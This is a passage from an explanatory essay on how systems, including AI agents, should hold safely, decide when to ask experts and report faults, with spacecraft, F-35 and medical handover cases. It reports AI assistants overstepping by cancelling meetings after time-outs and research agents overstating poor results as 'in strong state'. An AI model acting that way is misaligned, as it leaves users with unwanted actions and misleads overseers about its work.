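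Waiting also has risks. Stopped robotaxis have blocked traffic and fire engines in San Francisco, and Koopman suspects that criticism of these blockages encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the road quickly. Robotaxis caused similar obstruction during a later blackout. But a blocked lane usually does less harm, and more reversible harm, than moving a car with someone beneath it, so staying still briefly is the better default after an impact the software can't interpret.

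### Holding states for AI agents

An AI agent that works on software or records can also hold, but it has to decide what to stop and what to keep. Suppose an agent is moving customer accounts from an old database to a new one. Halfway through, it finds that some of the copied balances are wrong, and it can't tell why. It has four main options:

| Option | What it achieves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
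| Stop | The agent copies no more wrong balances. | Customers may find their accounts split between two incomplete databases. |
| Save a checkpoint | An expert can inspect the data, the logs and the agent's progress, and resume from there. | The saved copy includes the errors, and saving it does not stop them from spreading. |
| Undo recent changes | Customers return to the old database. | Payments made since the move may disappear, along with evidence of the cause. |
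| Continue with unaffected work | The agent can finish moving the product catalogue, which reduces the cost of waiting. | The same fault may be damaging the catalogue too. |

These options work best together. A sensible default is to stop the copying, save a checkpoint before anything else changes, and continue only with clearly separate work. Undoing the changes can usually wait for the expert, because it is a repair and can be the wrong one. If the company is about to bill customers from the wrong balances, however, the agent may need to undo them early, but it should still save the checkpoint first. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

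Stopping the agent also may not stop the jobs it started, so those have to be stopped too. A copying job can keep running on another machine, and other programs may already be using the new data.

Under JPL's rules for spacecraft, a fault response outside critical events should stop another command list only if one would interfere with the other. An agent can apply this test by checking whether its remaining tasks share data, accounts or tools with the failed one. JPL's rule against restarting cancelled commands also applies to agents, since one that reloads its task list after a pause could otherwise resume the faulty copying.

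When nobody knows the cause of a fault, it is hard to tell which work is unaffected. Spacecraft engineers face this problem too. JPL engineers recently described the current design of fault protection as unsustainable as spacecraft become more autonomous. They are combining a simulator with software that identifies the faulty component by comparing a spacecraft's behaviour with models of its hardware. A spacecraft that could do this reliably might turn off only the affected function instead of entering safe mode, which shuts down nearly everything.

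### Judging a holding state

The system must be able to hold safely for longer than the experts take to respond plus the time needed to carry out their advice. A spacecraft with sunlight and a stable orientation may have weeks. An F-35 pilot who circled for 50 minutes while consulting engineers could stay airborne only as long as the fuel lasted. A holding state may also end for reasons outside the system, as Cassini's did when a course correction fell due.

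A system waiting for help can endanger people outside it, such as a pedestrian under a stopped car or a patient in an ambulance behind it, though designers naturally consider the system itself first. An uncrewed spacecraft far from Earth rarely endangers anyone while it waits, so its safe mode is an incomplete model for machines that work among people.

Holding a system in a safe state can use up its fuel. NASA's ozone-mapping satellite TOMS-EP lost nearly all its fuel in safe mode on December 13, 1998. *The Recovery of TOMS-EP*, by Robertson, Sabelhaus and colleagues, reports that the satellite had entered safe mode successfully six times before. It first used its thrusters to face the Sun, then waited ten minutes for its reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that normally steer it, to run down. It was then supposed to start spinning slowly, which would keep it stable with very little fuel.

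This time the wheels were still turning after ten minutes, because their bearings had less friction than the designers expected. The satellite wobbled as it began to spin, and a flaw in the software's logic kept the satellite in thruster mode. The thrusters fired continuously against a motion they could not correct, which made the satellite spin faster and used about 25 pounds of fuel within six hours.

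Controllers had four short contacts with the satellite in that time and could have disabled the thrusters. But the satellite was correctly facing the Sun at each contact, and its readings did not directly show the spin. The falling tank pressure was a clue, but they did not interpret it in time. The team later slowed the spin with electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, and returned the satellite to work in under three weeks. Robertson and colleagues recommend using wheels instead of thrusters in safe mode where possible, because wheels don't use fuel and can add only limited spin.

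A fault may disable the holding state itself. TOMS-EP's designers tried to prevent this by running safe mode entirely on backup equipment, but their budget did not cover a full set of backup gyroscopes, so the satellite could not measure its spin in safe mode, when it most needed to. On Cassini, a severe loss of power would shut down the computer that ran safe mode. Its designers therefore gave the power system its own protection, which cut off non-essential equipment and restored power to the essentials. The computer could then restart and put the craft into safe mode.

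## Deciding whether to ask, how long to wait and when to act

A system in a holding state has time to consult an expert, but asking is worthwhile only if the expert's greater reliability justifies the delay. If the system asks, it also needs a take-back time, when it stops waiting and decides for itself. It can work out whether to ask and how long to wait using simple probability, if it has usable estimates of its own reliability, the expert's reliability and how long a reply will take.

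### The threshold rule

Suppose the system would choose the right action with probability p, and the expert with probability q. A wrong action costs L. Asking costs c, which is mainly the expert's time, plus an expected wait cost W, the harm or loss that builds up while the decision is pending. The expected costs are:

act alone: (1 − p) × L

ask: (1 − q) × L + c + W

Asking is cheaper when

p < q − (c + W) / L

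Being unsure is not enough to justify asking, because asking is worthwhile only if the expert is more likely to be right than the system.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. Suppose the expert is right 95 per cent of the time, and asking and waiting together count as a loss of 2. If a mistake counts as a loss of 100, the threshold is 0.93, and a system that is 90 per cent likely to be right should ask. If a mistake counts as a loss of 20, the threshold drops to 0.85, and the same system should act. A fixed cut-off, such as asking whenever confidence is below 80 per cent, gives the same result in both cases. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed cut-offs because they ignore the stakes and need retuning for each task. They propose that an agent weigh the expected gain from an answer against the effort it demands of the user.

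Two recent papers derive special cases of the threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies language models that make a prediction, then either act on it or pass the decision to a person. Its threshold is 1 minus the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error, so if the penalty for an error is four times that for asking, the model should ask when its confidence is below 75 per cent. The eight models tested behaved as if they had widely different thresholds. This is the general rule with an expert who is always right and no penalty for waiting. Those assumptions are reasonable when the task is to predict a person's own judgement, but not for a novel fault. If the expert is right 90 per cent of the time and the penalty for waiting is a tenth of that for an error, the threshold in this example falls from 75 to 55 per cent.

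*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one. Once the small model has finished its answer, the threshold is q − γ/L, where γ covers the larger model's computing and the delay. This is the general rule with c and W combined.

Sometimes waiting for an answer would do so much harm that asking is pointless. In *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, Morgan gives the example of a valve on Cassini that fails to close after gas has been let into the fuel tanks. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first reading reached Earth, more than an hour later. JPL's general policy is to automate a response only when ground controllers can't practically respond or when the fault needs action within a set time, and to leave other faults to the controllers.

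### Revising the estimate as work proceeds

A system can often estimate its chance of success better once it has started work. Shaikh uses the term "self-escalation" for a model that revises this estimate as it works and hands the task over if the estimate falls too low.

The starting estimate comes from the model's record on similar tasks. Each step of the work then produces a signal, such as how uncertain the model was about its next word. Engineers use past runs to measure how often each signal occurs in runs that end well and in runs that end badly, and the model updates its odds of success accordingly:

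new odds = old odds × (chance of this signal in a successful run / chance of it in a failing run)

For example, a 60 per cent chance of success is odds of 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, or a 43 per cent chance. A second such signal lowers the chance to 27 per cent. This calculation assumes the signals are independent evidence, so if the second merely repeats the first, the estimate falls too far.

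Before handing over a task, a model can take one more step and see what it reveals. A simple rule ignores this option and hands over as soon as the model's estimated chance of success is low enough that handing over has a smaller expected penalty than finishing alone. Shaikh tested this rule in simulated 40-step tasks, with penalties of 1 for a mistake, 0.15 for handing over and 0.002 for each step. It handed over 68 per cent of tasks, most of them at the first step, and 93.4 per cent of final answers were correct. A policy that allowed for future evidence handed over only 40 per cent and got 96.0 per cent right. Its threshold for handing over stayed below 0.1 until the last step, where it jumped to 0.75. The small model kept going unless it was almost certain to fail, because the penalty for another step was so small.

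Such patience is wrong when every step carries a high penalty, as it may when a machine is losing coolant. When Shaikh multiplied the penalty per step by ten, the best policy was to hand over immediately.

Shaikh also tried self-escalation on two real coding models, using 257 short programming tasks. Alone, the small model solved 62.3 per cent and the large one 80.9 per cent. With a fixed threshold, the small model handed over 37 per cent of the tasks, on average 29 per cent of the way through its attempt, and the pair solved 74.7 per cent. Together they produced about as much text as the small model would have alone, because it abandoned failing attempts early. This comparison somewhat understates the pair's cost, since text from the larger model costs more to produce. Shaikh did not test the more elaborate policy from the simulation on these models.

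The same test shows how easy it is to overestimate q. The large model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed, or 56 per cent, well below its overall rate. Tasks that the system fails tend to be hard for the expert too. For a novel fault, q should be the expert's chance of solving that kind of fault, which may be much lower than the expert's overall success rate.

### Assistants that waited too long

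The threshold rule doesn't cover what to do when no reply comes. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how this caused trouble in Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that about ten researchers at the University of Southern California used from June to December 2000. Each assistant, called Friday, tracked its user's location and could delay or cancel a meeting or tell colleagues that the user would attend. According to *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective, the project was meant to study coordination between agents, and the problem of how much an agent should decide for itself came up unexpectedly.

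The first version of the assistants learned from users' past choices which decisions to refer to the user. After referring a decision, an assistant waited indefinitely for an answer, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room and the user was absent. The team then added a five-minute time-out, after which an assistant with no answer acted by itself.

This helped, but there were still some dramatic failures. After time-outs, one assistant wrongly canceled the group's weekly research meeting and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he was unwilling to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

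The time-out was the same length for every request, but users took on average about five minutes to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If replies on the handheld arrived at random with a mean of an hour, only about 8 per cent would have come within five minutes. When the time expired, the assistant had to make the decision itself, even though it had asked the user because it was bad at making that decision. A short postponement would often have been safer than a cancellation, but the time-out rule did not compare the two.

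### Modelling the wait

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence. For example, an agent might ask the user, postpone a meeting if there is no answer, and finally decide alone. The model's inputs are the quality of each party's decisions, the distribution of reply times, the harm caused by waiting, and the drawbacks and effect of any action that allows more time.

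Let E be the expected worth of the expert's decision and S that of the system's own. W(t) is now the total wait cost by time t, f(t) describes how likely a reply is at each moment, and N(t) is the chance that none has arrived by time t. The expected values are:

act at once: S

wait as long as it takes: ∫ f(t) × [E − W(t)] dt, over all times t

wait until time T, then act: ∫ f(t) × [E − W(t)] dt, from 0 to T, plus N(T) × [S − W(T)]

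The second formula assumes that a reply eventually comes. In the third, the integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the last term covers the case where the system has to decide alone after the full wait, including the loss from that delay.

Now suppose that at time b the system pays a price K to move the clock back by v minutes, as Friday does by postponing a meeting. From then on, wait costs build up as they would have done v minutes earlier. If the system or the expert makes a decision worth Q at a later time t, its value after costs is

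Q − W(b) − [W(t − v) − W(b − v)] − K

The terms after Q are the wait cost before the postponement, the wait cost after it, and the penalty for postponing. One formula in the paper adds the bracketed cost instead of subtracting it, which would make later decisions more valuable. A later table has the correct signs.

Postponing is therefore useful only if the wait cost is accelerating. Suppose the total wait cost after t minutes is t²/10, so that it reaches 10 after ten minutes and 40 after twenty. The second ten minutes then add 30. If postponing at the ten-minute mark sets the clock back ten minutes, the next ten minutes add only 10, so postponing is worthwhile if its own cost is less than 20. If every minute added the same amount, postponing would save nothing. The system would instead need a good holding state, which lowers the wait cost per minute.

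Scerri and colleagues implemented the model as a Markov decision process, which finds the best action in each situation by considering the situations that could follow. The assistants' plans covered about 2,800 situations for each meeting. Each further postponement carried a larger penalty, and a fourth was not allowed.

The best plan depended on where the user was. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once scored 14.8, asking and later taking back control scored 41.9, and waiting without limit scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, acting at once and asking first both scored 14.6, so interrupting the user brought no benefit. The units are arbitrary, and the −277 is so low partly because the penalty for waiting is assumed to grow exponentially.

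After the change, the assistants never repeated the earlier failures. Their mistakes were usually minor, such as asking a few minutes sooner than necessary. This is encouraging, but the evidence is the developers' own account of one office, where a bad decision meant a missed meeting.

The team also found that the assistants asked most often when the penalty for rescheduling was moderate. When the penalty was small, an assistant could safely reschedule by itself, and when it was very large, it could safely leave the meeting alone. Raising the penalty for an error therefore may not make the system ask more often.

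### Calculating the take-back time

Suppose a right decision is worth 100 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each minute of waiting subtracts 1 point. The system is right with probability 0.70 and the expert with probability 0.95. Acting at once is worth 70 points on average, and asking is worth 95 minus the expected wait in minutes, so asking is better if the expected wait is under 25 minutes.

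If replies arrive at random with a mean wait of 10 minutes, asking is worth 95 − 10 = 85, and a time-out adds nothing. "At random" means that a reply is equally likely in the next minute however long the system has already waited. After half an hour of silence, the expected further wait is still 10 minutes, and the system can't recover the time it has spent. Waiting is therefore still worth 85 from that point on, against 70 for acting. Taking back control after 10 minutes would reduce the value of asking to about 79, because the system would miss many good answers that would have arrived later.

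Now add a 20 per cent chance that nobody will ever reply, perhaps because the message was lost. Silence is now evidence that no answer is coming. After t minutes without a reply, the chance that one is still on its way is

0.8e^(−t/10) / (0.2 + 0.8e^(−t/10))

This starts at 80 per cent and falls to about 60 per cent after 10 minutes. Waiting one more minute costs 1. If a reply is on its way, there is roughly a one in ten chance that it will arrive in that minute, and it would improve the decision by 25. The extra minute is therefore worth it as long as

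chance that a reply is coming × 1/10 × 25 > 1

That requires a chance above 40 per cent. The chance falls to 40 per cent when e^(−t/10) = 1/6, which is after 10 times the natural logarithm of 6, or about 18 minutes. The table shows how the choice of take-back time affects the result:

| Take-back time | Chance of a reply by then | Average wait | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | none | 0 min | 70.0 |
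| 5 minutes | 31% | 4.1 min | 73.7 |
| 10 minutes | 51% | 7.1 min | 75.6 |
| 18 minutes | 67% | 10.3 min | 76.4 |
| 30 minutes | 76% | 13.6 min | 75.4 |
| 60 minutes | 80% | 20.0 min | 70.0 |

A system that waits anywhere from 10 to 30 minutes for an expert before taking the decision back comes within about a point of the best result. If it waits an hour, it does no better than if it had never asked, and if it has no time limit, its losses could grow indefinitely.

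The chance of getting no reply matters more. The best take-back time rises to about 33 minutes if that chance is 5 per cent and drops to about 4 minutes if it is 50 per cent. An acknowledgement can therefore be valuable even if it contains no advice. If the system could find out immediately whether anyone was there, it would wait if so and otherwise act, which would raise its expected value from about 76 to 82.

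Two of the assumptions bias the calculation toward waiting. The first is that every minute of waiting is equally harmful. If the fault will cause serious harm after 15 minutes and the system's own repair takes 5, the system must take back control by the tenth minute, regardless of the result of the calculation above. The second is that a reply is as likely in the next minute as in the last. An expert may solve a novel fault in minutes or need days, so a long silence can mean that the problem is hard. The expected remaining wait then grows over time, and setting a time for the system to take back control can be useful even when a reply is certain.

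Spacecraft are also programmed to respond to silence as a possible sign of a fault. Cassini had a timer that made it start repairing its own radio after several days without a command. This was a kind of take-back time, though it measured the time since the last command rather than the time spent waiting for an answer to a question. Morgan notes that JPL normally makes fault responses stop after their last step, so that a false alarm can't keep them running forever, but the response to lost commands is the exception.

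### Working and searching while waiting

How much a wait matters depends on what else the system can do in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* shows that an agent with other useful work should often ask sooner. If it has nothing else to do, it may as well search for the answer itself first. If it has other work, searching would delay that work, while asking lets the agent continue as a person finds the answer. In one of the paper's examples, giving an agent one more piece of work raised the chance that a person would have to answer its question from 50 to 75 per cent. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it works.

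The paper also calculates when an agent should stop searching. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search succeeds 30 per cent of the time. After five failures, the answer probably isn't there, and the next search has only about a 2 per cent chance of success. Under the assumptions in the paper's example, an agent that has already asked should then stop searching and wait. An agent that hasn't yet asked should ask at once and search while it waits if the interruption would be minor, but search several times first if it would be major.

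The same approach could apply to a robot that reads its maintenance logs while it waits for an engineer. But the numbers would be harder to supply, because the model assumes that the agent knows the odds and that every answer is correct. The approach also becomes more complicated when several agents share one person, since each question can delay the others.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some losses are permanent, but expected values treat them as if later gains could make up for them. As Plaut and colleagues point out, a self-driving car can't compensate for a crash by driving superbly later. Small risks also accumulate. A system with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each decision has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it over 100 decisions.

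One way to allow for this is to count in L everything the system would have gone on to achieve. As L grows, the penalty for asking becomes negligible by comparison, and the threshold rises towards q. The system should then ask whenever the expert is more likely to be right, provided that waiting is safe. If waiting could also be fatal, the system has to compare its chances of survival. Suppose the fault in the earlier example will destroy the system after 15 minutes, replies take 10 minutes on average, and the system can act instantly. If it acts at once, it has a 70 per cent chance of survival. If it asks and waits until the last moment before acting alone, it has a 78 per cent chance of getting the expert's answer in time and an 89 per cent chance of survival overall.

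Designers can also keep some decisions out of the calculation. Users of Electric Elves could forbid their assistants to take particular actions, such as making any decision without them in the last five minutes before a meeting. The planner then rejected every plan that might lead to a forbidden action. A ban like this still works when the system's estimates are wrong. But a system that is forbidden to act has to wait, so the designers need to be sure that waiting is acceptable if nobody replies.

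Estimating the probabilities is a bigger problem, because a novel fault has no track record. Sometimes a rough range is enough. With an expected wait of 10 minutes, the threshold in the worked example is 0.85, so a system whose chance of being right is between 0.5 and 0.8 should ask. Small errors near the threshold also do little harm. If the system estimates its chance at 0.90 and acts, it loses 5 points on average if the true figure is 0.80, but 45 if the true figure is 0.40.

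DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost, by an amount that grows with the bias. Shaikh argues that improving the estimate therefore matters more than refining the decision rule, and that the worst cases are those where the system is confidently wrong. In one simulation, Shaikh gave 30 per cent of the failing runs the signals of successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, yet the system handed over fewer tasks, 37 per cent instead of 47.

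AI agents often overestimate their own chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three leading models of the time judge coding attempts by copies of themselves. After reviewing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73 per cent chance of success on average, but only 35 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Estimates made during the work were not much more useful. Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence as the work went on in 97 per cent of attempts, and its average drop was slightly larger in successful attempts than in failures. More recently, *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which carry out tasks by acting in an environment. Their forecasts also became less optimistic as they worked, but at the end they generally still overestimated how much they had completed.

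Engineers can correct a model's average overconfidence by comparing its past estimates with the results, but this doesn't help it distinguish good attempts from bad ones. If it gives nearly every task the same estimate, the threshold rule will make it ask about all of those tasks or none. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, seemed to help two of the three models make this distinction, but the sample was too small to be sure. In one case, the estimate for a faulty repair dropped from 85 to 25 per cent because the second reviewer found the reason it would fail.

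An estimate trained on the model's internal signals worked better in Shaikh's coding test. By the end of an attempt, it ranked a successful run above a failing one about 76 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. But it was trained on tasks of the same kind as the test, and no such examples would be available for a novel fault.

Finally, a fault can distort the estimates the system uses to decide whether to ask. A failed sensor might make a wrong diagnosis look certain, and a mistaken assumption can do the same. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, describes an agent that declared its work "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the standard method. Agents in the test tended to blame poor results on settings or insufficient training time rather than on the approach itself. In EVA 23, the drink-bag explanation raised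 the team's estimate of p and lengthened their estimate of the time to effect, and both errors made it seem safe to carry on.

A more careful calculation can't correct this, because the inputs are wrong. The system needs some triggers that don't depend on its own confidence. For example, it could ask for help whenever a repair step doesn't have the expected effect, even if it still rates its diagnosis as almost certain. Designers can also set the take-back time in advance, based on the worst plausible course of the fault, so that a reassuring diagnosis can't extend it. In a spacesuit, that would mean planning for a leak from the largest water supply until someone had ruled it out. These precautions will lead to some unnecessary questions and early decisions. The system also still needs permission for whatever it does when the time runs out.

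## Reporting the fault and what intermediaries lose

A remote expert can work only with the information they receive, which often comes through an intermediary, a person or program that relays messages between the on-scene system and the expert. The intermediary can drop or change part of that information. The loss of a US Air Force F-35 fighter in Alaska on January 28, 2025, is a well-documented example because the accident investigation board recorded what people at both ends of the call remembered.

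### The F-35 at Eielson

The jet taxied out at Eielson Air Force Base at about 10:42 a.m., in temperatures of around 0°F (−18°C). It waited 40 minutes while the pilots of five other F-35s dealt with minor faults. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Contaminated Hydraulic Fluid, Ice Led to Fiery F-35 Crash in Alaska*, which summarises the board's findings, this gave the hydraulic fluid in the nose landing gear time to freeze. Investigators later found that about 30 per cent of the fluid was water.

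After take-off at 11:22, the nose gear did not retract properly. When the pilot lowered it again, it did not extend fully, and the wheel was canted to the left. A jet that lands on a canted nose wheel may roll over or run off the runway. According to the 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash*, the pilot ran several checklists without success. The pilot did not know why the gear had failed.

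The pilot and a wingman circled the airfield at 9,500 feet for about 50 minutes while they sought advice. The pilot spoke to the supervisor of flying in the control tower, who called a hotline at the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and relayed messages between the pilot and the engineers. The group settled on a touch-and-go, in which an aircraft touches the runway and takes off again without stopping. They hoped the contact would straighten the wheel before the real landing. The pilot tried this at 12:18, but the wheel stayed canted. The people on the call then suggested a second, faster touch-and-go, which the pilot made at 12:48.

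The aircraft's weight compresses a strut in each main landing gear on the ground, and the strut extends again in the air. The flight computer uses sensors on the gear to determine whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air. Ice kept the right strut from extending fully after the first touch-and-go, and the left strut as well after the second. All the valid sensors now indicated that the jet was on the ground, so the computer switched to its control rules for the ground while the jet was flying at more than 250 miles per hour.

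The jet began to oscillate and stopped obeying the controls. The pilot ejected 372 feet above the runway and suffered minor injuries. The jet climbed to 3,205 feet by itself, stalled and crashed, a loss of $196.5 million. Checking the sensors against the jet's height above the ground might have exposed the error, but comparing them with one another would not have, because ice had affected them all in the same way.

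### Where each fact went

The pilot reported five fault codes, including some from the main-gear sensors. The three landing-gear engineers on the call recalled only three codes, all for the nose gear, but a senior officer recalled passing on all five. The table traces the main facts from the airfield to the engineers.

| Fact | At the airfield | Among the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| The nose wheel is canted. | The pilot reported it. | They knew, and their advice aimed to straighten it. |
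| There are three nose-gear codes. | The pilot reported them. | The landing-gear engineers recalled them. |
| There are also main-gear sensor codes. | The pilot reported them, and a senior officer recalled passing them on. | The landing-gear engineers did not recall them. |
| The jet is in Alaska at about 0°F. | Everyone knew. | They neither asked for this information nor received it. |
| Gear sensors can cause loss of control in extreme cold. | Nobody consulted the circular that described this. | Nobody consulted it here either, although their own company had issued it. |

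The circular was a maintenance notice Lockheed Martin had issued in April 2024. It warned that the weight-on-wheels sensors could cause problems controlling the aircraft, particularly in extreme cold. The main-gear codes and the temperature were the best clues that the notice applied, and the engineers apparently had neither in mind. As in the accidents Valinia describes, the organisation already had the missing knowledge.

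It is unclear from the conflicting memories where the main-gear codes were lost. The officer may have passed on fewer codes than they remembered, or the line may have been unclear. The engineers may also have heard all five and remembered only those that fitted a nose-gear problem. People's memories of a call can change once they know how it ended, so neither account can replace a recording.

### What the board concluded and what the record suggests

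The board concluded that water in the hydraulic fluid froze in the nose and main gear and caused the accident. It credited the pilot, engineers and supervisors with working through an unforeseen problem. But it found that the people on the ground could have consulted the circular and then advised a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of a second touch-and-go.

The claim that better relaying would have saved the jet is an inference. All five codes and the temperature would have given the engineers better reason to look for the circular, but they might still have missed it. They also knew which aircraft it was and could have searched for every recent notice about its landing gear. The relay was probably one of several weak points.

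It is also unclear whether waiting did harm. The struts stuck one after the other over half an hour, which suggests that ice was building up with time. But each touch-and-go also compressed the struts, and a frozen strut causes a false reading only if it fails to extend afterward. Waiting alone might therefore have done little damage if the plane had not touched down again after the first landing. The effect of waiting also depends on the temperature at 9,500 feet, which in an Alaskan winter is not always lower than at the ground. At the least, nobody on the call could safely assume that holding was harmless, because nobody knew the cause of the fault.

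A second F-35 had the same problem on February 6. Frozen, watery fluid kept its landing gear from fully retracting or extending, and its nose wheel was also canted to the left. The pilot did not notice the canted wheel and landed without incident. Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes from this that the January pilot could have landed safely. The landing is good evidence that a canted nose wheel need not cause a crash, but the second jet had spent less time outside, in warmer air, so it may have had less ice in its main gear.

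Another reason to think a full stop at 12:18 would have been safer is that a false "on ground" signal does little harm to an aircraft that stays on the ground. The touch-and-go was meant to reduce the risk from the nose wheel, but it put the jet back in the air, where the signal was dangerous. An engineer thinking only about the nose gear had no reason to foresee that danger.

### How information gets lost

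Information can disappear from a report in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

**Omission**, or leaving out a fact, is likely when an intermediary has to remember a list while handling a radio and a telephone. Suppose a pilot reports five codes to engineers through one intermediary, and each person passes on any given code 95 per cent of the time. The chance that all five codes get through both steps is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. If the pilot says "five codes" before listing them, an engineer who writes down three knows that some are missing.

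**Paraphrase** replaces exact words with looser ones. "Main-gear weight sensor" might become "a landing-gear code", which is true but no longer indicates which gear. Mission Control did similar damage when it misheard Parmitano's answer about his drink bag. The usual remedy is for the listener to repeat the message back and the sender to correct any errors.

**Filtering by hypothesis** happens when listeners keep the facts that fit their explanation and discount the rest. Reading the report back is a weaker defence here, because a listener may repeat every code and still treat two of them as irrelevant. Asking the expert which reported facts the diagnosis does not explain works better. If the expert had named the main-gear codes, someone might have looked them up before the second touch-and-go.

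**Missing context** consists of facts that nobody thinks to send or request. People at an Alaskan base in January have no reason to mention the cold, and an engineer elsewhere may not think to ask about it. Careful copying can't recover such facts because they were never in the message. The only reliable remedies are to ask for them every time or attach them automatically.

Fault reports lose less to omission and paraphrase when fewer people relay them. If the pilot speaks directly to the engineers, for example, there is one fewer step at which a code can be lost. But intermediaries can spare a busy pilot from managing a conference call, and they may know something the pilot doesn't. One compromise is to connect the pilot and the expert directly while the supervisor listens, takes notes and corrects mistakes.

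### Letting the expert see for themselves

An expert who can see the scene depends less on someone else's description of it. Stroke care offers one of the few randomised tests of how much this helps. The clot-dissolving drug alteplase can help a patient whose stroke is caused by a clot, but can make a stroke caused by bleeding worse. A hospital without a stroke specialist often has to consult one elsewhere quickly about whether to give it.

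In the STRokE DOC trial, Meyer and colleagues (2008) compared specialists who advised by video with specialists who advised by telephone. The decision was correct for 98 per cent of patients in the video group and 82 per cent in the telephone group, according to NEJM Clinician. The average time from the call to the decision was 65 minutes by video and 55 minutes by telephone.

Video raised q, the chance that the expert is right, by 0.16 and added ten minutes to the wait. Under the threshold rule, video is therefore the better choice when ten more minutes of waiting would do less than 16 per cent of the harm of a wrong decision. A slow leak easily meets this condition. If a fault will destroy the system in an hour, the 65-minute wait for video is too long and the telephone is the only option.

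The trial did not show that patients did better with video than by telephone. The groups had similar rates of death, disability after 90 days and bleeding after treatment. They received alteplase at similar rates, 28 per cent with video and 23 per cent by telephone. Detecting a difference in outcomes may take a much larger trial, or some of the wrong decisions may not have mattered much.

It is also unclear which part of the richer channel helped. *In-hospital stroke protocol outcomes before and after the implementation of neurological assessments* cites a pooled analysis of the STRokE DOC trials that also favoured video, but notes that the video consultations included remote viewing of brain scans. The benefit may have come from seeing the scan, watching the patient, or both. Specialists seem to value the scans highly. In *Telemedicine networks for acute stroke*, a worldwide survey of stroke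 networks, 93 per cent sent images, while 21 per cent held consultations without a video examination.

More recent evidence is encouraging but weak. *The Role of Videoconferencing Teleconsultation in Improving Transfer Efficiency and Functional Outcomes* is a retrospective study of 83 rural stroke patients. Doctors gave a clot-dissolving drug to 63 per cent of those who had a video consultation and 40 per cent of those referred in the standard way. The patients were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance.

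A video link may also not be available when it is needed. *Video consultation in the prehospital stroke chain of care* describes a 13-month attempt to connect nurses in 12 ambulances with neurologists. Only five of 44 eligible patients had a completed video consultation, partly because there was not enough equipment. An escalation scheme that relies on video therefore needs a spoken or written report that is good enough without it. *Content Analysis of Stroke Teleconsultation Recordings in the Moravian-Silesian Region, Czech Republic* found that the information in callers' spoken reports to stroke specialists was inconsistent in quality, and recommends a checklist.

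### Structured handovers

Hospitals have tested such checklists mostly on handovers, when one doctor passes a patient to the next at the end of a shift. The best-known format is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. The contingency plan sets out what to do if the patient's condition changes, and the synthesis is a form of reading back.

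*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports the main test of I-PASS, which covered 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals. After the hospitals introduced it, medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better communication was responsible for the improvement. Spoken handovers took barely longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

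The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without random assignment, so other improvements over the same period could explain part of the result. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the fall in errors cannot be credited to the format alone.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the programme to 32 hospitals. The share of observed spoken handovers with a good contingency plan rose from 29 to 78 per cent, and that with a good synthesis by the receiver rose from 31 to 83 per cent. Reported harm from poor handovers fell by 47 per cent. However, the doctors who reported the harm had taken the training and knew what the programme was meant to achieve. Several of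 the researchers also have a financial interest in a company that teaches I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed and separate statisticians analysed the data.

Randomised trials have been less favourable. In one by Parent and colleagues (2018), summarised in PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness*, intensive care staff felt better prepared for their shifts, but patients did not leave sooner or spend less time on ventilators. In a later randomised trial of I-PASS in six Argentine children's intensive care units, staff followed the format much more closely, but the rate of preventable harm stayed the same. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, covers studies up to mid-2024. It rates the evidence that I-PASS improves safety as moderately certain, and the evidence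 for a simpler format, SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), as less certain.

It is fairly clear that a reporting format can make people include more of the important facts, but less clear how often this prevents harm. The effect could be larger or smaller for novel faults than for medical shift handovers, where the patient usually has a known illness and the next doctor can go and examine them. A remote expert with an unexplained fault relies much more on the report, but the format's designers know less about what it should include.

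### Language models as intermediaries

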